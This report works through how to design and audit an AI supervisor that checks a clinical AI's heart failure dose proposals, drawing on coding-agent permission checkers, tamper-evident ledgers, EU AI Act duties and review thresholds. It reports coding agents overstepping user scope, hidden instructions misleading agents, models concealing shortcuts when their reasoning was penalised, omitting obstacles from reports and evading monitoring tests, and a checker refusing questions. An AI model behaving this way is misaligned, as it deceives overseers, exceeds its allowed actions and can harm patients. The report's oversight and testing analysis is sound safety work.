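Suppose the heart failure supervisor runs a rule check, a model's judgement and an audit in that order, and each catches 95% of the errors it examines. (These and the other figures in this calculation are assumptions.) To save money, the hospital lets each stage approve whatever looks sound and pass on only what looks suspicious. A faulty proposal then reaches the pharmacist only if all three stages flag it:

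share caught = 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7%

Of the 300 serious errors, the rule check approves 15, the model about 14 more and the audit another 14, so 43 reach patients. Adding a fourth stage of the same quality would cut the share caught to 81.5%.

The hospital could instead let any stage stop a proposal but let none approve it alone. An error now gets through only if every stage misses it:

share missed = 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125%

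That is 0.04 errors out of 300, which is unrealistically low because checkers tend to miss the same errors. If each stage misses 15 errors and 12 of them are the same for all three, those 12 get through. In the cheaper design, the overlap reduces the number of errors that get through from 43 to 21, because each stage approves fewer errors that the others would have caught.

The stricter design also delays more sound changes. The table is based on the assumption that each stage wrongly flags 2% of the sound proposals it sees, independently of the other stages. The assumed costs are $0.001 for a rule check, $0.02 for a model's judgement, $0.50 for an audit and $3 for a pharmacist's three-minute review. The table shows total costs for 10,000 proposals when the stages' misses are unrelated, and overlapping misses would change these totals only slightly.

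| Design | Errors approved, unrelated misses | Errors approved, overlapping misses | Sound changes held | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any stage may approve | 43 | 21 | Fewer than 1 | $930 |
| All three must approve | Fewer than 1 | 12 | 570 | $7,470 |
| Rules and model must approve, plus an audit for one proposal in five | Fewer than 1 | 12 | 421 | $3,290 |

Requiring all three approvals costs about $150 for each extra error stopped if the misses are unrelated, and about $720 if they overlap. Either amount seems small for stopping a potentially fatal dose. Audits account for most of the cost, so limiting them to the riskiest fifth of proposals cuts the total by more than half with almost no loss of safety in this example.

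The example probably undervalues audits, because it assumes that all three stages are equally good at finding every kind of error. The audit might be the only stage that finds the potassium result of 5.8. If the rule and the model both take the result from the draft, approval from both is little better evidence than approval from one. A hospital should audit any change that depends on facts the rule and the model can't check independently of the draft.

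The pharmacist is also a stage in the check, and she can approve proposals. If the supervisor catches all 300 errors and she rejects 95% of them, about 15 still get through. Her accuracy may also fall as the queue grows. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each tester's permission prompts. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of them. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

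Those testers weren't working on their own projects, and nearly all their other prompts were harmless. In the strictest design, about a third of the pharmacist's 870 cases would be real errors, which gives her more reason to pay attention.

### How coding tools stage their checks

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets the early stages of its check approve actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, because developers can review them later in the project's version history. Most other actions go to a model that gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If the model flags an action, it then reasons through the case and may approve it.

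In Anthropic's tests, the quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Adding the second look cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, the figure used in the retry calculation. It also raised the miss rate on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

Assuming those rates apply to the heart failure proposer, the quick filter would hold 825 sound changes and miss 20 serious errors. With the second look, the system would hold only 39 sound changes but miss 51 serious errors. The pharmacist would save about 39 hours, but 31 more serious errors would get through, or one for every hour and a quarter saved. That can be a fair trade in coding, where a wrongly blocked action usually means one retry. A hospital willing to spend three hours of pharmacist time to stop one wrong dose should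 send flagged cases straight to the pharmacist.

OpenAI's Codex relies first on a sandbox, a restricted workspace that limits the damage an action can do. In the snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues published, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. A separate agent reviewed the other 720. In OpenAI's tests, this reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which the agent overstepped and 0.7% of those in which hidden instructions had misled the agent. It also rejected 0.9% of real requests that users had approved, though some of those rejections may have been right, since users approve most requests without much thought. Prescribing has no equivalent of a sandbox, because every approved dose reaches a patient.

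Neither company presents its checker as a guarantee. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *Permission modes*, says not to use the checker in place of review for sensitive operations. Automatic checking is now the default for interactive sessions, except in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Their sessions start with a person approving actions.

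Independent tests produced much worse results. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague instructions, such as to delete old files, without specifying whose. The checkers blocked actions that went too far at about the same rate as legitimate ones. They approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the actions that went too far, respectively, and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of the legitimate ones.

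The checkers had little chance of doing better because, for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule the agent broke appeared nowhere in the instructions or in the results of its earlier commands. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Checker | Missed, vague request | Missed, stated rule | Wrongly blocked, vague request | Wrongly blocked, stated rule |
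|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model did not remove the need to state the rule. Codex and Qwen Code missed about as many cases as before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer the second-stage questions and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, Claude Code's false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

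The rule also helped the agents. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the rule included, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 attempts. The added sentences were complete and correct, though, and a hospital's first attempt at writing its rules may not be. The hospital should still give its rules to the proposer as well as the supervisor, because the supervisor doesn't have to correct a draft that already follows them.

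Codex's reviewer still missed some forbidden actions because it weighs whether the user authorised an action against how risky the action is. In one run with the rule stated, it gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. ClinGuard's gates avoid this because a low risk rating can't make up for a broken rule.

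### What the supervisor should see

A supervisor that sees only the proposal needs little compute and is hard to distract, but it can't check anything the proposal leaves out. For example, a command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in the results of an earlier search. The nine models in Yang and colleagues' common test missed 60% of forbidden cancellations when they saw the rule but not the search results, and 4% when they saw both.

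Showing the supervisor earlier results didn't help when the request left out the rule. Across all the tasks with vague requests, the average miss rate was 58% without the earlier results and 62% with them. When the request stated the rule, the miss rate was 9% without them and 2% with them. Likewise, a supervisor needs both the limit of 5.0 and the result of 5.8 to judge a spironolactone proposal.

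In Anthropic's first design, the checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The agent could use its explanations to talk the checker into a bad decision, and the results could contain hostile instructions from outside. The checker was worse at catching overreach when it saw both. It missed the least when it saw only the actions, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

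These findings may conflict less than they seem. Anthropic's checker often had to infer what a user had consented to, and a longer transcript contains more remarks that it could mistake for consent. With a written rule, the checker has less to infer. Anthropic has since given its checker more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. After that change, the miss rate on artificial attacks designed by the safety firm Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

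OpenAI also shows its reviewer the agent's visible updates and the results of the agent's commands, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look things up without changing anything.

The heart failure supervisor should get the hospital's written rules as well as the draft, the messages and its own access to the record. The proposer should submit its reasons as separate claims that the supervisor can check, such as "potassium 4.6, clinic sample, five weeks old", instead of an argument for 50 mg.

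The proposer's reasoning can still be useful, because it may reveal a misunderstanding that isn't visible in a tidy draft. The hospital could have a separate monitor read the reasoning and let it send cases to the pharmacist but not approve them. A persuasive but mistaken argument could then lead the monitor to miss an error, but it couldn't get the dose approved.

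## Keeping a record that outsiders can audit

Even a well-built check will sometimes approve a wrong dose. A hospital investigator, a regulator or the patient's lawyer will then want to know which results the system had at the time, which rule it applied and who could have stopped the change. None of them was there, so they depend on what the system recorded.

### The argument from auditability

Wu and colleagues treat this record as one of the supervisor's main products rather than something to reconstruct after an accident. The prescribing system has to wait for the supervisor's verdict before anything happens to the patient, and the supervisor has to give a reason and the version of the rule it applied along with that verdict. A proposer that checks its own work has no such required pause, and the only record it leaves is its own account.

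For the spironolactone draft, that account might read "potassium 4.6, within the limit, no side effects". Even if all of it were accurate, an investigator couldn't tell whether the proposer had looked for a newer result. The supervisor's record would show the query to the laboratory system, the time of the query and the result of 5.8.

The argument depends on a model's account of its own work being poor evidence, which is well supported. It also depends on a supervisor's record being better evidence, which is true only if the hospital designs the record well.

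### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

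An AI's account of its work can also get worse while its behaviour improves. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. The heart failure proposer could make a similar omission if a laboratory query timed out. If its draft gave 4.6 as the latest potassium without mentioning the time-out, readers would not know to look further.

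Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful as models improve. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found people and software could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially less well than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The newer model had more control over what it wrote, and it sometimes avoided detection in tests designed to make it evade monitoring. Outside such tests, a model that proposes heart failure drugs has no obvious reason to hide anything, but an investigator still can't tell from a tidy explanation alone whether it is complete.

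### A supervisor can make up its reasons too

If a supervisor built on a language model gives its verdict before its reason, it may produce a reason to fit the verdict. Writing the reason first doesn't prove that the reason determined the verdict. In Dong's experiment with falsified scientific reports, the AI auditor was right about two reports for unsound reasons, so a log of those two would show correct verdicts with bad explanations.

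The reason a supervisor gives may not reflect how it reached its decision, but keeping the reason short and factual limits the damage. If the supervisor rejects a dose increase with the note "Potassium 5.8, limit for an increase 5.0", an auditor can check that against the laboratory system. A note like "The increase seems unwise given her overall condition" contains no specific claim to check.

The hospital can also test whether the stated reason mattered by rerunning the supervisor on the stored data with the 5.8 removed. If the supervisor still objected, something else must have contributed to the verdict. A model can give different answers to the same question, so the hospital would need several reruns with the 5.8 and several without it. A coded rule doesn't need this test, because the comparison that produces the verdict also produces the reason.

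### Making a single agent auditable

Reruns like these don't require a second AI. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an emergency-care agent that has no separate supervisor but records its own decisions in detail.

Decision2Care bases its decisions on a model's probabilities instead of having the model write them as text. At each step, ordinary software called the controller asks the model a question, such as which action to take next or whether to order a particular blood test, and the model returns a probability for every option. The controller then applies fixed rules. It takes the most probable action, and it orders a test if the probability is at least 0.5. It logs the question, the patient data given to the model, all the probabilities and the rule it applied. A reviewer can later ask the model any of the questions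 again with the same data.

In one case, a patient had abdominal pain shortly after surgeons removed the gallbladder. From the patient's history alone, the model gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, which was impossible, and 0.05 to pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The model raised the probability of a clot to 0.45 after a scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a scan of the chest. A reviewer can see both the early mistake and the result that corrected it.

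Bao and colleagues also removed test results to see which ones mattered. Accuracy for pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points without two enzyme tests used to diagnose it. Removing the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference. The agent was confident but wrong in four cases, and the researchers traced each error to a single imaging report.

The detailed record didn't make the agent slow. On 546 past emergency admissions, Decision2Care was right 86.5% of the time and took a median of 2.2 seconds per case. Three versions of a text-writing agent were right between 86.1% and 91.7% of the time but took more than 90 seconds. Decision2Care was less accurate on heart failure, at 64.6% against about 80% for the others, though only 13 patients had it.

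This is a serious counterexample to the argument from auditability. A hospital can get a good record from one agent if it stores the evidence, the options and the rule at every step. But the log doesn't record why the model chose 0.96 rather than 0.60, and reruns only show which results the number depends on. The design also keeps a small separation of duties, because the controller writes the log and the model can't edit it.

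A good record doesn't prevent a bad dose. If Decision2Care had handled the spironolactone case with only the 4.6, its log would have recorded the mistake accurately, but the patient would still have received 50 mg. The main reason to use a supervisor is therefore to stop errors. Since every proposal has to pass through it anyway, it is also a convenient place to create the record.

### What a usable record contains

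ClinGuard's decision record lists the evidence, the rules that applied, the alternatives, the verdict and the people who confirmed it. Each claim is listed with its source, a time and any conflicting evidence. The table shows a similar record for the spironolactone draft, with all entries invented.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and time | Proposal 4417, first draft; verdict at 14:32 on 3 December 2026 | Whether the verdict came before the action |
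| Exact proposal | Spironolactone from 25 mg to 50 mg a day | What the verdict covers |
| Proposer's evidence | Potassium 4.6, hospital clinic, 29 October | What the draft relied on |
| Supervisor's evidence | Potassium 5.8, urgent care clinic, 1 December | What the supervisor found for itself |
| Scope of the search | Query completed; all connected laboratories; private laboratories excluded because they have no connection | What the supervisor could have missed |
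| Rules and versions | K-2, version 4: no increase above 5.0. K-3, version 1: above 5.5, a pharmacist reviews the present dose | Whether the rules were in force that day |
| Verdict and reason | Route: potassium 5.8 breaks K-2 and triggers K-3 | Whether the reason supports the verdict |
| Checker version | Software build 212, with the name and version of any model | Which system to rerun |
| Human decision | Heart failure pharmacist opened the case at 14:51, ordered a repeat test and paused the drug | Who acted, and when |

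The record needs to include the rule version because policies change. If the hospital lowers its potassium limit in January, an auditor who applies the new limit to a December verdict could blame the supervisor for following the rule in force at the time.

The checker version matters for a similar reason, and ClinGuard stores a code that identifies the exact software that produced each verdict. But the hospital still can't rerun a case if the supervisor used a commercial model that the vendor has since withdrawn. The contract with the vendor should therefore specify how long old versions will remain available.

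The record should also include what people decided after the supervisor's verdict, and why. Suppose the pharmacist had overruled the supervisor and approved 50 mg because she believed the blood sample was damaged. If the record left out her reason, an auditor would see only that the hospital ignored a correct warning.

### How a hash-chained ledger works

A complete record is of little use if someone can rewrite it after a patient comes to harm. ClinGuard protects its records with a ledger whose entries depend on one another. It uses hashes, the short codes that change when the data behind them change. Applied to the spironolactone case, the process would work like this:

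1. The system takes a snapshot of the patient's data before the proposer drafts anything, and computes its hash.
2. The proposer submits the 50 mg draft, tied to that snapshot by the hash. The system hashes the draft too.
3. The supervisor gives its verdict. The system hashes the verdict with its reason, and whatever action follows from it.
4. The system puts these hashes into a small ledger entry, adds the hash of the previous entry and signs the result. The full record stays in the hospital's database.
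5. The next case repeats the process, and its entry includes the hash of this one.

In symbols, with H for the hash function and n for the position in the ledger,

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Real hashes are much longer than the invented ones below.

| Entry | Case | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Another patient, approved | 7c1e | a93f |
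| 102 | Spironolactone, routed | a93f | 40d2 |
| 103 | Another patient, returned | 40d2 | e86b |

Suppose someone later changes the 5.8 to 4.8 so that the warning disappears. The altered record no longer matches the hash stored in entry 102. If the person updates that hash to match, the hash of entry 102 is no longer 40d2, but entry 103 still contains 40d2. To hide the change, the person would have to recompute entry 103 and every entry after it.

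The protection adds almost no delay. In Wu and colleagues' bench tests, adding an entry typically took less than 0.04 milliseconds whether the ledger held 100 entries or 100,000, and checking all 100,000 took about two-thirds of a second. With 32 users at once, adding an entry took about 9 milliseconds.

The hospital alone runs ClinGuard's ledger, which is not a blockchain, and this avoids the overhead of having several organisations agree on each entry. Wu and colleagues see a use for shared ledgers only where no single administrator has authority, as between a hospital and an insurer.

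### What an insider could still do

A hash chain exposes careless edits, but a database administrator with full access could change a record and then recompute the whole chain. She could also delete the newest entries, leaving a shorter chain with no visible break. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that she might also replace the software that checks the chain.

Signing each entry makes the record harder to falsify. The system signs with a secret key, and an auditor can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the entry. An administrator can't forge a signature without the secret key, but could use it to rebuild the chain and sign every entry again, so the people who run the database shouldn't control the key.

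To guard against that administrator, the hospital regularly sends the newest hash to an outside witness, an organisation it doesn't control. The hash reveals nothing about any patient, but it depends on every earlier entry. If the hospital later presents a ledger that doesn't produce that hash, someone has rewritten or removed an entry.

Witnessing protects only entries made before the last hash was published. At 40 proposals a day, publishing daily leaves up to 40 recent entries open to rewriting. Publishing hourly would leave about 5, assuming an eight-hour day. ClinGuard also requires write-once storage and a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff.

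None of these measures prevents someone from recording a false entry. A vendor that runs the supervisor could invent a verdict, sign it and send its hash to the witness like any other. Attestation makes this much harder. The supervisor runs inside protected hardware, which issues a signed statement of the supervisor's exact code and settings. The hardware ties the signing key to that code, so an auditor can tell whether an entry came from the approved supervisor.

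| Protection | What it exposes or prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Log outside the proposer's reach | The proposer editing its own history | Edits by the hospital or the vendor |
| Hash chain | A change to one old entry | Recomputing the chain or cutting off its end |
| Signatures | Forgery by anyone without the key | Forgery by someone who has it |
| Outside witness | Rewriting or removing entries after publication | Changing newer entries, or recording false ones from the start |
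| Attestation | Entries from software other than the approved version | Faulty approved software, false laboratory data or broken hardware security |

Ghanem and Al-Bander's numerical model helps set priorities, although its results depend on values they chose. In the baseline case, an audit with a weak auditor, a similar model and ordinary provider logs finds none of the hardest faults. Using a more independent auditor or a very different model doesn't change that, because some faults leave no trustworthy trace. Witnessed, signed records raise the worst-case detection rate to 17.4%.

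In the model, attestation added nothing further until Ghanem and Al-Bander included fabricated records among the threats. Any audit without attestation then had a worst-case detection rate of zero. A hospital should probably pay for witnessing first if it runs its own supervisor, and require attestation if a vendor runs the supervisor on the vendor's servers.

### Intact records can still mislead

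These protections all deal with changes to a record, but none ensures that the record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and hashed their contents. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the content. For 74 of those, the download had stopped at exactly the software's size limit, and the hashes, though correct, covered only the beginning of each file.

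A laboratory query could fail in the same way. If it returns at most 50 results, oldest first, and the patient has had 60 tests, the newest potassium result would be missing. The ledger would still preserve the hash of this incomplete snapshot, so the record's scope field should show whether the query finished and whether it reached a limit.

The ledger can't contain a case that never reached the supervisor. To find such cases, an auditor should compare the ledger with the prescribing system's list of dose changes. Every change that the proposer started should match an approval by the supervisor or a documented decision by a person. Any change with neither must have bypassed the check, even if the hash chain is intact.

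### What EU law requires, and when

In an EU hospital, the heart failure proposer would probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Software that recommends treatment is usually a medical device that an outside body has to assess, and the Act classifies AI in such devices as high-risk. The supervisor might be high-risk as well, because an AI system meant to prevent or reduce risks to health has a safety function under the amended Act. A supervisor that consists only of human-written rules may fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

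Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, set out which duties belong to hospitals and which to vendors. These are the ones that concern records and oversight:

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Vendor | The system records events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Keeping logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Vendor and hospital, for the logs each controls | At least six months, unless other law says otherwise |
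| Oversight by design (Article 14) | Vendor | People can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it |
| Oversight in use (Article 26) | Hospital | Competent, trained staff with the authority and support to oversee it |
| Monitoring (Article 26) | Hospital | Staff watch how the system performs and report risks |

Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that Article 12 doesn't require logs to reveal tampering, so an ordinary database that an administrator can edit might comply. Six months is also a short time to keep medical logs, because a patient may complain years later. A hospital would do better to keep them for as long as it keeps the patient's notes.

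Article 14 requires oversight by people, so an AI supervisor doesn't satisfy the duty by itself. In Wu and colleagues' own reading of the law, ClinGuard meets the duty by sending cases to staff and requiring their signatures. If the pharmacist saw only the cases that the supervisor routed to her, she wouldn't see changes it wrongly approved. She or a colleague should also be able to inspect approved changes and switch the system off.

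None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and the triage of emergency patients
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which includes most AI medical devices, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*

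Guides written before July can therefore be wrong about the timing. In June, Dennstädt and colleagues told hospitals to prepare for August 2026. They also cite an EU survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready, so the delay may be useful.

Systems already in use by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Cooley notes that this exemption covers a whole product model, so a vendor could keep selling an unchanged system to new hospitals. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change, and some public hospitals may count as public authorities.

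In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate reform of the medical device rules that could make the 2028 date for medical devices irrelevant. As drafted, it would free AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could add specific requirements later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026. Until the reform is settled, a hospital that wants these records should require them in its contract with the vendor.

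## Setting thresholds and testing the supervisor

An investigator can use a good record to reconstruct one wrong approval. To learn how often the supervisor is wrong, the hospital has to compare the supervisor's verdicts with answers it knows to be correct. It then has to decide how many misses and false alarms it can accept.

### Why accuracy is misleading

Suppose the heart failure supervisor's miss rate and false alarm rate are both 5%. In this table, a flag is any verdict other than approval.

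| | Approved | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong proposals | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Sound proposals | 9,215 | 485 | 9,700 |
| All proposals | 9,230 | 770 | 10,000 |

The supervisor is right in 9,500 of the 10,000 cases, so its accuracy is 95%. Approving every proposal would be 97% accurate, so a hospital that chose by accuracy would buy a supervisor that approves everything over one that catches 285 serious errors. Sound proposals outnumber faulty ones by 32 to 1, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms.

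Each error rate is misleading without the other, because a supervisor can get a false alarm rate of zero by approving everything or a miss rate of zero by flagging everything. A vendor should report the two rates separately, with the number of cases used to calculate each.

Even with two respectable error rates, only 285 of the 770 flags (37%) are real errors. That share depends on the proposer's error rate e as well as on the supervisor's miss rate m and false alarm rate f:

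share of flags that are real = e·(1 − m) ÷ [e·(1 − m) + (1 − e)·f]

| Proposer's error rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 3% | 37% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.3% | 5% |

If the vendor improves the proposer so that it errs in 1% of cases, the pharmacist will see about five false alarms for each real error, up from fewer than two. The supervisor will seem to her to have got worse, even though it hasn't changed.

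### When a person should look

A review costs time and delays treatment, so it is worth doing only if the proposal is likely enough to be wrong. Let p be the probability of a serious error, C_harm the cost of carrying one out, C_review the cost of a review, and r the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The expected costs are:

- approve without a review: p·C_harm
- review first: C_review + p·(1 − r)·C_harm

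Reviewing is cheaper when p·r·C_harm is greater than C_review, which gives the routing rule:

send the case to a person if p > C_review ÷ (r·C_harm)

Suppose a serious error costs $20,000, the pharmacist catches 80% of errors, and a review costs $20 ($3 for her three minutes and $17 for the harm of making a patient wait). The threshold is then 20 ÷ (0.8 × 20,000), or 0.125%, which is 1 case in 800.

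This threshold is lower than the average error rate among approved proposals, which is 0.16% (15 errors in 9,230 proposals). Reviewing all of them would cost about $185,000 and prevent 12 errors that would together cost $240,000. On these assumptions, the hospital should have a person check every proposal, which the supervisor was supposed to make unnecessary.

Small changes reverse the result, though. If the supervisor's miss rate were below about 3.8%, the average approved proposal would fall under the threshold. The rule also assumes that the pharmacist never rejects a sound change. If she wrongly rejected 2% of sound changes, and each wrong rejection cost an assumed $500, the threshold would rise to 0.19% and reviewing everything would lose money.

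The threshold is also more precise than any probability the hospital can compare with it. A model's stated confidence can be treated as a probability only after someone has checked it against known outcomes, which takes many cases when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.125%, 800 labelled proposals would contain one error on average, and the hospital would need many thousands to tell 0.1% from 0.2%. It can more realistically use the rule to rank broad groups of cases, such as dose increases in patients with failing kidneys, and to see which assumptions matter.

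### How much a reviewer catches

The most important of those assumptions is r, the share of flagged errors that the pharmacist catches. If r is 0.8, the pharmacist approves 57 of the 285 serious errors that the supervisor flags. The supervisor misses another 15, so 72 reach patients. Halving the supervisor's miss rate would prevent only 6 of them, while raising r to 0.9 would prevent 28 or 29.

Several measurements of r are far below 0.8. Biro and colleagues (2025) had primary care doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients. The doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to epocrates, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

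People do better in some settings. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, equivalent to an r of about 0.88. This task may be easier because a doctor checking the note of her own consultation knows what was said. Omissions are hard to spot, however, according to the same review.

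| Reviewer | r | Routing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, checking a coding agent's commands | 0.14 | 0.74% |
| Doctors checking AI-drafted replies | 0.33 | 0.30% |
| The heart failure pharmacist (assumed) | 0.80 | 0.125% |
| Clinicians checking speech-recognition notes | 0.88 | 0.11% |

The thresholds use the same assumed costs as before. This rule sends fewer cases to a worse reviewer, because reviews that catch few errors aren't worth doing. The uncaught errors still reach patients, so a hospital that measures a low r should try to raise r rather than accept the higher threshold.

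One cause of a low r is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than the heart failure proposer is. Rarer errors might be harder to notice, but the experiment didn't test that.

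Training doesn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's advice. Doctors offered correct advice scored 84.9%, while those offered advice with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

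A pharmacist who receives a flag should do better than these doctors, who saw unmarked drafts, because the flag shows her that the potassium is 5.8. The closest evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a trial with 72 doctors. Half saw ChatGPT's general accuracy figure and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only ChatGPT's advice. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. A green light on a faulty draft could also make a reviewer less careful.

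### Alert fatigue and limited time

Too many false alarms also lower r. For decades, hospitals have used prescribing software that warns of allergies and drug interactions, and staff dismiss most of the warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017) puts the override rate at 49% to 96%. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (2018) cites a study of two hospitals in which doctors overrode 2,280 of 2,455 alerts. It also cites a study in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

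The override rate means little until the hospital compares it with the share of alerts that are false, because many overrides are justified. In the heart failure example, 63% of the flags are false alarms, and a perfect pharmacist would override exactly those. A pharmacist who overrode 90% would dismiss 693 of the 770 flags. Only 485 are false, so she would approve at least 208 of the 285 real errors. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) explains that false alarms turn overriding into a habit, and clinicians then overlook the true ones.

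Anthropic found that users of its coding agent reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Plans may need changing more often, but we would also expect this difference if people read a few substantial requests and click through many small ones. That possibility is a reason to keep the number of flags low.

At three minutes each, the 770 flags take 38.5 hours over a year, or about nine minutes per working day. That is manageable, but three minutes may be optimistic. Clinicians in one simulation cited in *For the record* needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit an AI-drafted note. At that pace, the flags would take 58 hours.

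A fixed budget of time replaces the threshold of 0.125%. If the hospital can spare 100 hours a year, the flags use 38.5 of them and the rest is enough for 1,230 more reviews. The hospital should spend that time where each minute prevents the most harm, so it should rank the remaining cases by

p·r·C_harm ÷ minutes needed

All else being equal, a case that takes nine minutes to review has to be three times as likely to be wrong as one that takes three to get the same priority. Some cases above the original threshold won't get a review, and the hospital should record that as a decision about staffing instead of treating those cases as safe.

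### Three ways to test

The hospital can get test cases with known answers in three ways.

**Seeded faults with controls.** A tester takes a sound proposal, changes one thing and gives the supervisor both the altered copy and the original, which is the control. The control might be an increase to 50 mg for a patient whose newest potassium is 4.4, and the altered copy might add a newer result of 5.8 to her record. The supervisor passes only if it flags the altered copy and approves the control. Without the control, a supervisor that flagged everything would pass every test. Sion and April's verifier would also look like a success, because it found the most planted faults, even though it blocked most correct programs.

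Seeded faults are easy to produce, but they cover only errors that the tester thought of, and they may be easier to find than real ones. Anthropic's checker missed 5.7% of the artificial data leaks but 17% of the real cases of overreach. These are different kinds of fault, so the gap can't be attributed to realism alone, but a hospital that tested only on artificial cases could badly underestimate its supervisor's miss rate.

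During shadow mode, clinicians can label natural errors by reading real proposals and deciding which were wrong before anyone sees what the supervisor decided. But misses are rare. If clinicians reread 500 approved proposals at random, they would expect to find 0.8 of the 15 errors, with a 44% chance of finding none. They should therefore sample more heavily where errors are likely and correct for this when they calculate the overall rate.

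Wu and colleagues propose a procedure of this kind for ClinGuard. Clinicians who didn't write the rules review a sample weighted toward cases near the cutoff. The working minimum is a few hundred cases for each type of task and hospital unit. When the clinicians disagree, the hospital records the disagreement as evidence that the rule is unclear.

**A hospital can test the supervisor during live use by inserting known faults.** Airports test baggage screeners this way, adding images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. The hospital could mix proposals for invented patients with real ones and block the system from carrying out the fake proposals. Anthropic took a similar precaution with its testers, changing only the text of the prompt so that approving it ran nothing dangerous. Each invented case can test both the supervisor and the pharmacist. Staff should know that the hospital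 inserts such cases, but not which ones they are, and the hospital should limit their number because each one takes time away from real patients.

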